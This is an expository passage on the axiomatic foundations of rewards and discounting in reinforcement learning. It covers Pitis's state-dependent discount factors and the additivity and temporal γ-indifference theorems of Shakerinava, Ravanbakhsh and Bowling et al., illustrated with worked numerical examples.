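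## Seven axioms that stop short of a constant discount factor, 2019

Meyer and Epstein derived their variable discount factor from preferences over lotteries of whole trajectories, which an agent in an MDP never chooses directly. In 2019 Pitis, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, started from an agent that controls what it does next and asked what conditions its preferences must meet if it plans rationally. His seven axioms lead to the Bellman equation, except that the discount factor may vary with the state and action.

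### Three paths along a cliff

Pitis assigns utilities to seven possible walks along the side of a cliff. Each walk goes on forever, and the cliff has three parallel paths. At each step the walker either stays on the same path or drops to the one below, and can never climb back up.

| Starting path | Walk | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| low | stay for ever | 100 |
| middle | drop to low at once | 80 |
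| middle | stay for one step, then drop to low | 70 |
| middle | stay for ever | 0 |
| high | drop to middle, then to low | 70 |
| high | stay for one step, then drop twice | 60 |
| high | stay for ever | 50 |

The walker likes the low path best and the middle path least, perhaps because there is a beach at the bottom and a view at the top. These preferences don't look irrational, yet no MDP with these three states and a constant γ below 1 can reproduce the numbers.

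This follows from the walks that begin with one step of staying put. On the middle path, that step followed by a future worth 80 makes a walk worth 70, so the step's reward must be 70 − 80γ. On the high path, the step followed by a future worth 70 makes a walk worth 60, so its reward must be 60 − 70γ. The reward for staying on the middle path is higher by 10(1 − γ). Staying for ever multiplies a reward by 1/(1 − γ), so the MDP's value for staying on the middle path for ever is exactly 10 higher than for the high path, whatever γ is. With γ = 0.9, the rewards are −2 and −3, and the values are −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high one. But the walker's own utilities are 0 for the middle path and 50 for the high one, so the walker prefers the high path.

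Either the walker is irrational or the MDP is too narrow. Deciding which requires some account of what rationality demands.

### What the agent compares

Pitis first had to settle what the agent's preferences are about. Preferences over trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions, are ambiguous because a trajectory can be judged by its outcome or by the quality of the decisions in it. Suppose a driver overtakes on a blind bend, meets nobody and gets home early. This trajectory has a better outcome than a slow, careful drive but contains worse decisions. How much worse depends on what the driver would have done if a lorry had appeared, which the trajectory does not record. Someone who switches between these standards could prefer each drive to the other, which a rational preference should not allow.

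Policies alone aren't enough either, because how good a policy is depends on where the agent is. If a world has two regions with no route between them, one policy may be better than another in the first region and worse in the second.

Pitis therefore compares prospects. A prospect (s, Π) is a starting state s and a policy Π that the agent follows from there. The policy may depend on the time and the past, and it may be randomized. Prospects are compared before any chance event has happened, so the driver's prospect includes the danger of the blind bend whether or not a lorry comes.

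Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh later objected that prospects, which are pairs of states and policies, form a vast continuous space. They worked instead with finite trajectories, which one can at least list. Pitis also conceded that there was no obvious way to collect people's preferences over prospects, since existing methods for learning from human preferences had used actions, policies and trajectories.

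A prospect leaves out how the agent reached s. To justify this omission, Pitis assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on the date or the history, an assumption he calls Markov preference. The diner who dislikes repetition violates it unless the state records yesterday's dish. Pitis offers several justifications for the assumption, some better than others. One could consider only choices at the start, but then the agent has no later preferences for its plans to agree with. Agents that maximise a discounted sum satisfy the assumption automatically, but using this to justify the discounted sum would be circular. Many learning programs can respond only to the current state, but reason does not require this limitation. His most general answer is to enlarge the state until it contains everything about the past that matters to the agent.

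### The axioms

Write p, q and r for lotteries over prospects, and p ≻ q when the agent strictly prefers p to q. Write aΠ for the policy that takes action a now and follows Π afterwards, and T(s,a) for the lottery over next states that results from taking a in s. The seven axioms are:

1. Asymmetry: if p ≻ q, then not q ≻ p.
2. Negative transitivity: if not p ≻ q and not q ≻ r, then not p ≻ r.
3. Independence, as in the vNM axioms.
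4. Continuity, as in the vNM axioms.
5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if Π and Ω produce the same stochastic process from s, the agent is indifferent between (s, Π) and (s, Ω).
6. Dynamic consistency: (s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) exactly when (T(s,a), Π) ≻ (T(s,a), Ω).
7. Horizon continuity: let Π_nΩ be the policy that follows Π for n steps and Ω after that. As n grows, U(s, Π_nΩ) approaches U(s, Π).

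Axioms 1 and 2 restate completeness and transitivity for strict preference, so the first four axioms together give the utility function U in axiom 7. Pitis argues for only one of these four, asymmetry.

Axiom 5 lets the agent ignore instructions for situations it can never reach. For example, a robot that will never leave the office can ignore its policy's instructions for the beach. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis later defined a prospect as the stochastic process itself, which made this axiom unnecessary.

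Dynamic consistency requires that if the agent, when planning, prefers Π to Ω for everything after its first action, it still prefers Π once it has taken that action but before it learns which state comes next. It need not prefer Π in every state that might follow, because Π may be better on average over those states but worse in one of them.

### From consistency to a Bellman equation

The central proof takes one state s and one action a at a time. There are two natural scores for a plan Π that the agent might follow after taking a in s:

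F(Π) = U(s, aΠ)
G(Π) = E[U(s′, Π)]

F is the utility of the plan before the step, and G is its expected utility after the step, averaged over the possible next states s′.

By dynamic consistency, F and G rank plans in the same order. If a policy uses a coin toss to choose between plans Π and Ω, its F is the average of F(Π) and F(Ω), and its G is the average of G(Π) and G(Ω). F and G are therefore vNM utility functions for the same ranking of lotteries over plans, so by the vNM theorem they can differ only in their zero and their unit.

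The reason is short. Pick a good plan B and a bad plan W, and let Π be any plan between them. By continuity there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between Π and a gamble that gives B with probability p and W otherwise. Hence

F(Π) = F(W) + p[F(B) − F(W)]
G(Π) = G(W) + p[G(B) − G(W)]

The same p appears in both lines because both scores represent the same indifference. Solving the second line for p and putting the result into the first gives F(Π) = R + ΓG(Π), where

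Γ = [F(B) − F(W)] / [G(B) − G(W)]
R = F(W) − ΓG(W)

Γ is positive because B beats W on both scores. A similar calculation covers plans better than B or worse than W. (If the agent is indifferent between all plans after the step, any positive Γ will do.) Since s and a were arbitrary, for every state, action and plan,

U(s, aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a)E[U(s′, Π)]

The proof derives a reward for each step and a multiplier on the future from the agent's preferences alone. The multiplier is the gap between B and W before the step divided by the gap after it. In an MDP this ratio is the same for every state and action. But the proof handles each state and action separately, and no axiom connects their ratios.

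The averaging step also contains an assumption about time. Kreps and Porteus's agent keeps to its plans but may care whether a coin is tossed now or later. Pitis's theorem leaves no room for that preference, because the proof treats a lottery held now over plans as the same object as a policy that randomizes between those plans after the first step. An agent that can only rank these objects cannot express a preference for learning the result early. Anyone who thinks such a preference is reasonable will therefore want to dispute the set-up, whatever they think of the seven axioms.

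### What the cliff walker is doing

The theorem gives a way to calculate the multipliers from the walker's utilities. On the high path, dropping at once is worth 70 and staying forever is worth 50, a gap of 20. If one step of staying comes before each, the values become 60 and 50, a gap of 10. So Γ = 10/20 = 1/2, and the reward must be 25, because 50 = 25 + ½ × 50. On the middle path, the gap is 80 without the extra step and 70 with it, so Γ = 7/8 and the reward is 0.

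Pitis gives a complete set of values that reproduces all seven utilities:

| Move | R | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| stay on high | 25 | 0.5 |
| drop from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| stay on middle | 0 | 0.875 |
| drop from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| stay on low | 10 | 0.9 |

The seven utilities determine only the values for staying on the high and middle paths, so other numbers would also work for the remaining moves. Horizon continuity holds too, because each further step of delay on the high path brings the value closer to that of staying for ever, from 70 to 60, 55 and 52.5. The walker therefore satisfies all seven axioms, and the MDP was too narrow.

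In Pitis's example, the multipliers describe only how much the walker cares about what comes later. Such multipliers could also be chances of survival, as they were for the foraging animal, but here the walker never falls.

Variable multipliers make individual rewards harder to interpret. Lowering all utilities by 100 changes no preference. In an MDP it subtracts the same amount from every reward, but here it subtracts 100 × (1 − Γ), which varies with the multiplier Γ. The reward for staying on the high path falls from 25 to −25, while the reward for staying on the middle path falls only from 0 to −12.5, so the high path no longer has the larger reward. A designer therefore can't rely on comparing rewards without their multipliers, because the ordering depends on an arbitrary choice of zero for utility.

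An MDP agent also satisfies all seven axioms, so they permit a variable discount factor but do not favour it over a constant one. Bowling and colleagues credit Pitis with a normative argument for the variable factor, which is that a fixed one cannot capture every preference we might consider rational. That argument depends on the list of axioms being complete. An eighth axiom could bring back the constant factor by requiring indifference between one coin toss that settles several periods and a separate toss for each. Anyone defending that axiom would have to explain what is wrong with the walker's preferences.

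### Multipliers above 1

The proof also sets no upper bound on Γ. A value above 1 means a step widens the gap between good and bad futures. For instance, someone may care more about how the next decades go after having a child.

Horizon continuity is the only axiom that limits such multipliers, and it does so only over the long run, not at any single step. Suppose Γ were 1.2 for staying on the high path, with the reward still 25. Dropping at once is worth 70, but delaying the drop by one step is worth 25 + 1.2 × 70 = 109, by two steps 155.8, and by three steps about 212. The value keeps growing without limit as the delay lengthens, so the axiom excludes this walker.

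Pitis changes one detail of the example to make 1.2 acceptable. Each time the walker tries to stay on the high path, there is now a 1/2 chance of tripping and sliding down to the middle one. Let x be the value of trying to stay high for as long as possible and dropping to the low path after a trip. Then

x = 25 + 1.2 × (½x + ½ × 80)

which gives x = 182.5. Each step multiplies the stakes by 1.2, but the walker has only an even chance of still being on the high path to enjoy them, so the combined weight on remaining there is 0.6 per step.

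The same reasoning gives a general condition. Each policy in a world with finitely many states has a matrix whose entry for s and s′ is Γ in state s times the probability of moving from s to s′. The nth power of this matrix gives the weight that an agent in each state puts on each state n steps later. Pitis proves that under horizon continuity all these weights tend to zero as n grows, provided that the utilities of the available policies vary enough from state to state. The utility of a policy is then a convergent sum of the kind White had proposed, except that White required every discount factor to be at most 1.

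Meyer and Epstein had considered a trajectory that repeats one step for ever, and concluded from it that the multiplier can never exceed 1. Pitis replies that an agent need not evaluate a trajectory that cannot happen. He points out that a chess program does not need to evaluate a game in which a player makes the same opening pawn move over and over. On the slippery cliff, the probability of staying on the high path for ever is zero, so the value of staying there for ever does not affect the value of any prospect.

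The reply is more persuasive about impossible trajectories than about unlikely ones. The walker could stay on the high path for 50 steps, and the rewards from those steps, weighted by their multipliers, would total more than a million. Utility has no upper bound across the possible trajectories, and the expectation is finite only because the probability of staying high falls fast enough with each step. If the chance of tripping dropped from 1/2 to 1/10, the weight on staying high would be 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 per step and the sum would diverge. The dividing line is a 1/6 chance of tripping. A walker with these rewards and multipliers is therefore rational on a slippery cliff but irrational on a safer one, which is odd if goals are supposed to be independent of facts about the world. Bowling and colleagues, who define goals without reference to any environment, restrict the discount factor to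 the range from 0 to 1.

Pitis left open whether the standard algorithms still converge when some multipliers exceed 1. Economists faced a similar problem in practice, because some of their models of near-zero interest rates use discount factors such as 1.02. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (Stachurski and Zhang, 2019) replaced the usual bound with a condition called eventual discounting, which requires that for some number of steps n, the expected product of the next n discount factors is below 1, whatever the starting conditions. A factor that alternates between 1.02 and 0.9 qualifies, since the product over two steps is 0.918. Under this condition and some mild technical ones, the Bellman equation holds, an optimal policy exists, and value iteration and policy iteration find the optimal values. In this model the discount factor depends on outside conditions that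 the agent cannot influence, whereas Pitis's walker changes it by choosing a path. Another work, *Dynamic Programming*, comes closer to Pitis's case because it lets the discount factor depend on the state, the action and the next state, and it gives conditions for optimality that are weaker than a fixed bound below 1.

### The optimizing MDP

A defender of the standard model could accept all of this and still argue that an MDP is good enough in practice, because what matters is finding the best policy. Pitis proves a result that supports this defence. Let U*(s) be the utility of acting optimally from s, and U*(s,a) the utility of taking a first and acting optimally afterwards. Choose any constant γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and define the reward as

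R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γE[U*(s′)]

In the resulting MDP, the agent's optimal policy is still optimal and has exactly the right value from every state. Any single departure from that policy also has exactly the right value, as long as the agent acts optimally afterwards. Pitis calls this the optimizing MDP, and it is unique for each γ. Ng and Russell's earlier theorem gave a whole set of rewards that could explain an observed policy, since the policy alone contains less information than the agent's complete preferences.

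The walker's best policy is to drop to the low path as fast as possible, and the optimizing MDP assigns that policy the correct value at every γ. It does not always do so for policies that repeatedly depart from the best one.

| Walk | True utility | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.875 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, drop twice | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| high, stay one step, drop twice | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
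| high, stay for ever | 50 | 50 | −10 | −30 |
| middle, stay for ever | 0 | 60 | 0 | −20 |

A discount factor of 0.5 gives the right value for staying on the high path, and 0.875 gives the right value for staying on the middle path, but no single factor gives both values.

This matters for an agent that never finds the optimum. Suppose a learning program starts on the high path and has not discovered that it can get from the middle path to the low one. It must choose between staying there and dropping to the middle path for good. With the multipliers in Pitis's table, staying on the high path is worth 50 and dropping is worth −2. In the optimizing MDP with γ = 0.9, staying is worth −30 and dropping is worth −20, so a program that maximises its rewards will mistakenly drop, as it will at every other constant γ.

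Pitis also derived a formula for the size of such errors. For a policy that keeps the agent in one state, it reduces to

true shortfall = (1 − γ)/(1 − Γ) × shortfall in the MDP

where the shortfall is the difference between the policy's value and the optimal value from that state. With γ = 0.9, staying on the high path and staying on the middle path both fall short by 100 in the MDP. The true shortfalls are 0.2 × 100 = 20 and 0.8 × 100 = 80. An agent that closes the gap in the MDP completely also closes the true one, which is some comfort. But an agent that closes part of it may make things worse, because the conversion rate differs between policies.

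He thought this could be a serious problem for general-purpose agents. He wrote that humans are the only such agents we know of and that they are far from optimal. Preferences over everything an agent might do could be so complicated that no agent, human or artificial, ever finds the best policy. If so, the ranking of suboptimal policies guides behaviour, and the optimizing MDP gets that ranking wrong.

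He suggested two remedies. One is to give the agent Γ as well as R, and to infer both when learning goals from behaviour. The other is to have the agent first choose a goal and then solve an MDP built for that goal alone. People may find it easier to rank a few goals correctly than to rank every detailed course of action.

Specifying Γ would be hard, however, because its value depends on how long a step lasts and small errors have large effects. Raising a constant factor from 0.990 to 0.991, for example, increases the value of a steady stream of rewards by 11 per cent. Pitis proposed asking instead for the total weight that a policy gives to each state over the whole future. For the cliff walker, staying on the high path for ever counts as 2 rewards of 25, and staying on the middle path as 8 rewards of 0. These totals do not depend on the length of a step, and people may have better intuitions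 about them.

### Choosing where to start

The table of walks ranks taking the high path forever above taking the middle path forever. No walker chooses between these, because a walker on one path is not at the start of the other. Within any decision process, an agent only chooses between prospects that begin in the same state. The vNM theorem also needs comparisons between prospects that begin in different states, because its lotteries mix them.

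Pitis fills this gap with a thought experiment from political philosophy. John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it, and the economist John Harsanyi had used a similar idea in 1953. Pitis imagines a state before the process begins, from which the agent chooses between lotteries over starting states and policies. He adds that this is partly realistic, because a designer can set a robot's memory before switching it on and may not know exactly which setting corresponds to which history. But he admits that the designer cannot set the state of the outside world. A choice among settings would also reveal the designer's preferences, which helps only if the robot is supposed to share them.

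Without this device, choices made on the high path determine the utilities of walks from that path only up to a zero and a unit, which can be chosen separately from those for other starting states. If we double these utilities and leave the others alone, no choice that the walker can actually make will change. The reward for staying on the high path rises from 25 to 50, and its multiplier is still 1/2. For the drop to the middle path, the reward becomes −4 and the multiplier rises from 0.9 to 1.8. So unless comparisons between starting states are meaningful, a multiplier above 1 on a move between states may reflect only a choice of units.

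The multipliers for staying put still hold, because they compare two gaps on the same scale. The walker's choices within a single state are enough to reveal them. On the high path, waiting one step before dropping is worth 60, the same as a fair coin toss between dropping at once and staying for ever (½ × 70 + ½ × 50). On the middle path, waiting one step is worth 70, the same as a 7/8 chance of dropping at once and a 1/8 chance of staying for ever. With a constant discount factor γ, the probability of dropping at once would have to be γ on both paths, but for the walker it is 1/2 on one and 7/8 on the other. The case against a constant factor in this three-state world therefore doesn't depend on the veil.

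The device would be unnecessary for another reason if the agent added up undiscounted rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved that such an agent's choices from one starting state determine its preferences from every state it can reach. The utility of a journey that begins in one of those states is the utility of the whole journey from the starting state minus the utility of getting there. With variable multipliers, the subtraction gives the later journey's utility multiplied by an unknown number.

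Pitis's positive result, a single utility function with rewards and multipliers that depend only on the state and action, needs the veil when outcomes depend on chance. Consider a robot that helps Alice in one room and Bob in another. Each of two corridors leads to either room with equal probability. If the robot takes the left corridor, it values a minute of help for Alice the same as a minute for Bob when planning. The right corridor delays Alice, so if the robot takes that one, it values a minute for her the same as two for him. Inside each room, it ranks its options the same way whichever corridor it took, so the difference shows only in the plans it makes before knowing which room it will reach.

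The theorem rules this robot out. It applies one function U to both rooms, which fixes the exchange rate between Alice's minutes and Bob's regardless of the route. The veil and the assumption that history does not matter behind it make that exchange rate meaningful. Yet a robot that tries to make up for a delay it caused does not seem to be reasoning incorrectly.

Pitis himself came to doubt the device. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, he observed that there is no reason without it to think that differences in utility from one starting state are comparable with differences from another. The value of the next state may then depend on the state and action that led to it. He applied this to agents that combine several people's preferences and found that the combined discount factor is undetermined until someone decides how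 to compare utilities across states, a normative question he did not answer.

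## Which axiom yields a sum of rewards, 2022 to 2025

Pitis's axioms let the discount factor change from one step to the next, so the standard MDP needs a further condition. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh looked for one in 2022, and Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney did so in 2023. In both groups' work, the agent ranks lotteries over finite histories instead of Pitis's prospects.

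### Three axioms of increasing strength

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's agent acts in an environment with states, actions and transition probabilities but no rewards. A transition t consists of a state, an action and the next state. A trajectory is a finite chain of transitions, each starting in the state where the previous one ended, and the empty trajectory ε contains no transitions. The agent's ranking of lotteries over trajectories satisfies the vNM axioms, but these axioms alone do not relate the utilities of different trajectories.

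Earlier theorems about additive utility usually assume that any outcome can follow any other. In a trajectory, each step must begin in the state where the previous one ended. This leaves fewer combinations to compare, so Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh needed stronger axioms. They considered three, each of which implies the one before it.

The weakest is memorylessness. Write τ·L for the lottery that puts the trajectory τ before whatever L brings. If L and M start in the state where τ ends, then τ·L ≿ τ·M exactly when L ≿ M. By the same uniqueness argument that Meyer, Epstein and Pitis used, the utilities with and without an extra first step can differ only in their zero and unit, so

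u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) > 0 and u(ε) = 0

This is Pitis's recursion, with a multiplier m(t) in place of Γ. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach it with one axiom beyond vNM.

Setting u(ε) = 0 removes an ambiguity in Pitis's version, where the reward for staying on the cliff's high path could be 25 or −25 depending on an arbitrary choice of zero. Here zero is the value of doing nothing further, so a step has a positive reward if the agent would rather take it and then stop than stop at once. The rewards are unique except for their unit. This requires the agent to have preferences between histories of different lengths, including one in which nothing happens.

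Memorylessness allows an agent to prefer one option at each step, taken alone, yet prefer the sequence made of the other options, because an earlier choice can change the multiplier on later rewards. Suppose a traveller chooses a first leg to a town and a second leg onwards. Taken alone, the scenic first leg is worth 2 and the motorway 1, while the coastal second leg is worth 6 and the inland one 5. The scenic leg is tiring and halves the weight of what follows, whereas the motorway leaves it unchanged. The scenic and coastal legs together are worth 2 + ½ × 6 = 5, and the motorway and inland legs are worth 1 + 5 = 6, so the traveller prefers the second trip even though each of its legs is worse when taken alone.

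Additivity, the second axiom, forbids it. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be trajectories that end in the state where L and M start, and let N and K be any lotteries. The axiom is that

p(τ₁·L) + (1−p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1−p)K

holds exactly when it holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. If N and K are the same, independence removes them, and choosing the empty trajectory for τ₂ leaves memorylessness. The extra strength comes from cases where N and K differ.

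The proof that additivity forces every multiplier to be 1 takes a few lines. Take a step t and a trajectory τ that can follow it, with u(τ) ≠ 0. The agent is certainly indifferent between these two lotteries, because they are the same lottery:

½τ + ½ε ~ ½ε + ½τ

Think of the first half of each as what happens if a coin lands heads. Additivity lets us put t in front of the heads branch on both sides:

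½(t·τ) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½τ

Doubling the utilities gives r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1. (If the agent is indifferent between stopping after t and every way of continuing, m(t) has no effect, so we can set it to 1.) The utility of a trajectory is then the sum of its rewards.

An impatient agent therefore violates additivity. With a discount factor of 0.9, r(t) = 3 and u(τ) = 10, the left-hand lottery is worth ½ × (3 + 9) = 6 and the right-hand lottery is worth ½ × (3 + 10) = 6.5. The agent prefers the right-hand lottery because t does not delay τ there.

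Path-obliviousness, the strongest of the three axioms, is for agents that care only about where they end up. It lets us replace the trajectories in one branch on both sides of a comparison, provided that the replacements lead to the same final states with the same probabilities. If some state gives access to all the others, the utility of any trajectory from s to s′ is φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ, the "potential", assigns one number to each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest chess and freestyle swimming as activities that fit this axiom, unlike gymnastics and diving, where how one reaches the end matters. A trajectory that returns to its starting state has zero utility under this axiom. The can-collecting robot could therefore work for a year, finish with the battery level it started with, and get zero utility, unless its state also included a count of the cans.

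| Axiom added to vNM | Utility | Numbers required |
|---|---|---|
| none | unrelated for different trajectories | one per trajectory |
| memorylessness | u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ) | two per transition |
| additivity | u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ) | one per transition |
| path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) | one per state |

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

The additivity theorem yields an MDP without a discount factor. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recover discounting by changing the world instead of the preferences. In their model, each transition ends the interaction with some probability T. To imitate a discount factor γ, they replace T with 1 − γ(1 − T). A transition that had no chance of ending the interaction now has a chance of 1 − γ. If it had a 5 per cent chance and γ is 0.9, the new chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 per cent.

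This is Shapley's device from 1953, and it leads to the same policies as discounting. The two differ when the hazard changes. Suppose a robot has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down at each step, and an engineer then makes it completely reliable. If the robot discounted only because it might break down, it should now give next week's rewards the same weight as today's, whereas an impatient robot would go on discounting.

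On this account γ is a fact about the world rather than part of the agent's preferences, and an engineer could estimate it from breakdown records. That is a good reason to discount where such a hazard exists, though no axiom of preference can guarantee that the hazard is constant. A designer can also invent a hazard to keep the total reward finite. This is often convenient, because without one an endless sum may have no limit, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh have to assume that the limits exist when they prove that some best policy ignores the past. But the axioms do not justify the γ that the designer chooses.

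### Reading the reward hypothesis phrase by phrase

Bowling and colleagues wanted one theorem that covered discounted, total and average reward. They also thought that nobody could settle Sutton's hypothesis before deciding what each phrase in it means.

"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" defines "goals and purposes" as a preference relation over lotteries on finite histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because histories contain observations rather than states, the environment need not be Markov or fully observable. The preference relation also covers histories that cannot occur in a given environment.

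Agents choose policies, so Bowling and colleagues need a rule for turning preferences over histories into preferences over policies. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some length n onwards, the agent always likes its n-step histories at least as much. For example, suppose one policy loses 100 at the start and then gains 4 per step, while another gains 2 per step. The first policy has a lower total before step 50, an equal total at step 50 and a higher total afterwards, so it is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that, when rewards are undiscounted, a policy with a higher long-run average reward is always better by this rule.

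Some pairs of policies cannot be ranked. If one policy yields the reward stream 2, 0, 2, 0, … and another yields 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, the lead in total reward changes at every step, so neither counts as at least as good as the other, even though the agent can rank every pair of finite histories. The two would be equal under Jonsson's averaging. Abel, who co-authored the 2023 theorem, and Ho later described this way of comparing policies as a natural view but "just one choice".

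"Cumulative sum" includes any sum of rewards discounted under Martha White's scheme, which gives each transition its own discount factor between 0 and 1. A "received scalar signal" may be a number the agent computes from its latest observation and action, or one a designer sends. If a designer sends it, the preferences concern what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent can see. The designer multiplies each reward by all the discount factors so far before sending it, so the agent only has to add up the numbers it receives.

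Finally, a goal can be "well thought of" as maximising reward if some reward function and discount function rank policies in the same order as the goal does. With these readings, the hypothesis becomes a mathematical statement, and one can ask which preferences make it true.

### Temporal γ-indifference

A preference relation contains no numbers, but it can express how strong one preference is compared with another. Suppose an agent with utility u prefers A to B by α times as much as it prefers C to D:

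u(A) − u(B) = α[u(C) − u(D)]

Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + α turns each side into the expected utility of a lottery. The equation therefore means that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries:

1/(1+α) A + α/(1+α) D ~ 1/(1+α) B + α/(1+α) C

Bowling and colleagues use this to state that a step t shrinks the gap between two futures by a factor γ(t). Their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is that for all lotteries A and B and every step t,

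1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

For example, let u(A) = 10, u(B) = 4, r(t) = 3 and γ(t) = 0.5. Then t·A is worth 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, t·B is worth 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, and the two probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The left side is worth 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 4 = 20/3, and the right side is worth 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 10 = 20/3. If the step instead multiplied the gap between A and B by 0.7, t·A would be worth 10 and t·B 5.8. With the same probabilities, the two lotteries would be worth 8 and 7.2, so the indifference would fail.

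When γ(t) = 1, the agent faces two histories with equal chances and must go through an extra step t before one of them. The axiom requires the agent not to care which history the step delays, however much better one history is than the other.

The Markov Reward Theorem is that preferences satisfy the four vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h, where u is a vNM utility function with u(ε) = 0. One direction of the proof needs only a single substitution. Let r(t) be the utility of taking t and stopping, and apply the axiom with h for A and the empty history for B. Multiplying the expected utilities by 1 + γ(t) gives

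u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Conversely, if the recursion holds, u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every history h, so it has the same value for any two histories. Setting those two values equal and rearranging gives the axiom.

The new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is equivalent to the earlier additivity axiom if γ(t) is 1 for every step, given the vNM axioms. If γ(t) can be any positive number, it is equivalent to memorylessness. So in its general form, it adds little to memorylessness except an upper limit of 1 on γ(t). Meyer and Epstein derived that limit from bounded utility, whereas Bowling and colleagues include it in the axiom.

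After a step with a discount factor of 0, all futures are equally good. The 2022 version of memorylessness rules this out unless they were equally good before the step. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Adam Oberman restated memorylessness to allow it. Under their version, an event either preserves the ranking of all futures or makes the agent indifferent between them, as the end of a game does.

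### One discount factor for every step

The Markov Reward Theorem still allows a different discount factor for each step, so it does not single out the standard MDP. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* requires a single γ between 0 and 1 to satisfy the indifference for every event and every pair of futures. The paper's theorem covers rewards that are lists of numbers in order of priority. With the continuity axiom each list has only one entry, and the theorem reduces to this: preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference with a single γ if and only if

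u(e·τ) = r(e) + γu(τ)

for every event e and sequence of events τ. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

u(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) = r(e₁) + γr(e₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹r(eₙ)

The agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of this sum. If the events are state-action pairs, r(e) is the reward R(s,a) of an ordinary MDP. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the sum is also defined for infinite histories. Whether the transitions are Markov depends on the environment and can't be inferred from the agent's preferences.

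The single-γ axiom excludes Pitis's cliff walker, whose multiplier differs between paths. An agent meets these conditions if and only if it maximises an expected sum of rewards discounted at a constant rate.

### An axiom that already contains γ

Because the characterisation is exact, a goal that no discounted sum represents must violate at least one of the five axioms, and one can look for the violation in a particular choice between lotteries. On Bowling and colleagues' reading of the reward hypothesis, the theorem settles which preferences rewards can represent, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the hypothesis as "axiomatically settled". The theorem does not show that a rational agent must have preferences that rewards can represent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reads the same conditions as limits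 on what a reward can express, since anyone who accepts the hypothesis can encode only goals that make all outcomes comparable and commensurable.

Temporal γ-indifference has an obvious weakness as a justification of the MDP. Bowling and colleagues started from the equation they wanted, u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)], and translated it into lotteries, so the discount factor appears in the axiom itself. Independence, by contrast, can be defended without reference to utilities, by the argument about a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. For γ = 1, one can at least argue that the agent must go through the extra step in either case. For γ = 0.9, the agent has to be indifferent when the probabilities are exactly 10/19 and 9/19, whatever the step and the futures. It is hard to justify those numbers except by saying that the agent discounts at 0.9.

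*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), which studies how to infer goals from people's choices, takes the existence of a reward function as its first axiom instead of deriving it. This is reasonable for work on a different problem, and it assumes no more, logically, than a list of axioms equivalent to the existence of a reward function would. Such a list is worth having only if the separate axioms are easier to defend than the conclusion.

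It is possible to remove γ from the list. Keep memorylessness, and require the agent not to care which of two equally likely first steps comes with the better of two futures. As in Meyer and Epstein's recursion, this indifference makes the multiplier the same for every step. (This works in Bowling and colleagues' setting, where any step can precede any future. Keeping the constant at or below 1 takes a further condition.)

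In an appendix, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh offer a condition of this form to replace additivity, and trace it to Meyer (1976). Their version applies to initial trajectories of any length, including the empty one. Since the empty trajectory leaves the future's weight unchanged, and a step can be exchanged for it, the multiplier must be 1. The version for single steps allows impatience, as long as every step reduces the future's weight by the same factor.

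So γ's appearance in the axiom is a fixable flaw in presentation. But the exchange condition is the old requirement to be indifferent between one coin toss that settles a whole life and a new toss every year. Rewriting the axiom gives people who prefer separate tosses no reason to change their minds.

### Checking a task against the axioms

The axioms can be useful to a designer even if rationality does not require them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is "somewhat difficult to interpret" and suggest judging it by what it implies. It implies that an agent can ignore any parts of a trajectory that are already fixed and optimise each remaining part separately. They think it may be easy to check whether this holds for a given task.

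A courier who earns a fixed fee per parcel passes the check, since neither the parcels already delivered nor a delivery booked for the evening affects the value of a parcel at noon. The traveller with the tiring scenic route fails, because the fixed part of the trip changes the best choice for the rest. If the trip ends in the town, the scenic leg is better, by 2 to 1. If the traveller has already booked the coastal leg, the motorway is better, by 7 to 5.

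Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that passing the test does not prove additivity. For instance, an agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 violates additivity but passes whenever the options take the same number of steps, because the fixed later part then adds the same amount to each option.

Temporal γ-indifference provides a more precise test. Choose a future A that the designer prefers to another future B. For a step t, compare a gamble that gives t·A with probability q and B otherwise with a gamble that gives t·B with probability q and A otherwise. At the value of q where the designer is indifferent,

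γ(t) = (1 − q)/q

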